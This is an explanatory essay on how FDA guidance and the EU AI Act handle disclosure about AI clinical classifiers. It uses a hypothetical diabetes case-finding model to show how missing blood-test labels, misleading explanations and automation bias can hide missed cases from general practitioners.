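The FDA aims to finalise its advice on AI-enabled devices and to draft advice on generative AI during the fiscal year that began in October 2026 (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026). In August it published a discussion paper on generative AI, which Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) summarises. The discussion paper changes no rules, but it ranks software by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Those two scales would not separate eye screening,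 where researchers can count the missed cases, from an equally independent classifier whose missed cases nobody can see.

### What a clinician can review when labels are missing

The FDA recommends that developers of exempt software describe in plain language how the software works, which data they used and how well it performed in validation. A clinician should be able to judge whether the data represent her own patients. One FDA example of inadequate disclosure is software trained on 100,000 mammography cases from ten sites. Its developer doesn't explain which inputs the software uses, which of them influenced a recommendation, or how cases vary by site, breast density and ethnicity.

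The developer of a diabetes classifier could supply all this and still leave out the main problem. Suppose the product information lists 300,000 patients, breaks them down by age, sex and ethnicity, and gives an AUC of 0.86 at a separate hospital. The driver's GP could find nothing wrong with this. But she would also need to know how many of the patients counted as healthy had ever had a blood test, and how many of a random sample of low scorers turned out to have diabetes when tested. The FDA's recommendations don't specifically require these figures, though they are broad enough to cover them, since they include the quality of the data and groups in which nobody has tested the software's performance.

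EU law places more of this work on developers. Article 10 of the AI Act requires them to examine their data for bias and for gaps that could prevent compliance, and missing blood tests are an obvious gap. Like Article 14, it does not yet apply to medical devices, and the Commission may limit it.

Even full disclosure about the model wouldn't let a GP correct an individual score. She might learn that the model underestimates risk in men who rarely visit, but not by how much it underestimates a particular man's risk. An explanation of the score could mislead her further. If the software shows that a patient's few visits lowered his score, that accurately describes the model, but she may take it as a sign that he is healthy.

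The FDA also recommends that software show the clinician when an expected input is missing. For the driver, a note that his record contains no blood sugar result would be more useful than the explanation, because his GP could order the test. But developers often leave such results out of a case-finding model's inputs because they would reveal the diagnosis. The software would then not report the result as missing, since it isn't an expected input.

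The GP may never open that screen. The FDA's definition of automation bias includes failing to act because no prompt appeared. If the software shows only high scores, the driver's GP receives no recommendation about him, so she can't use her right to review the basis for one.
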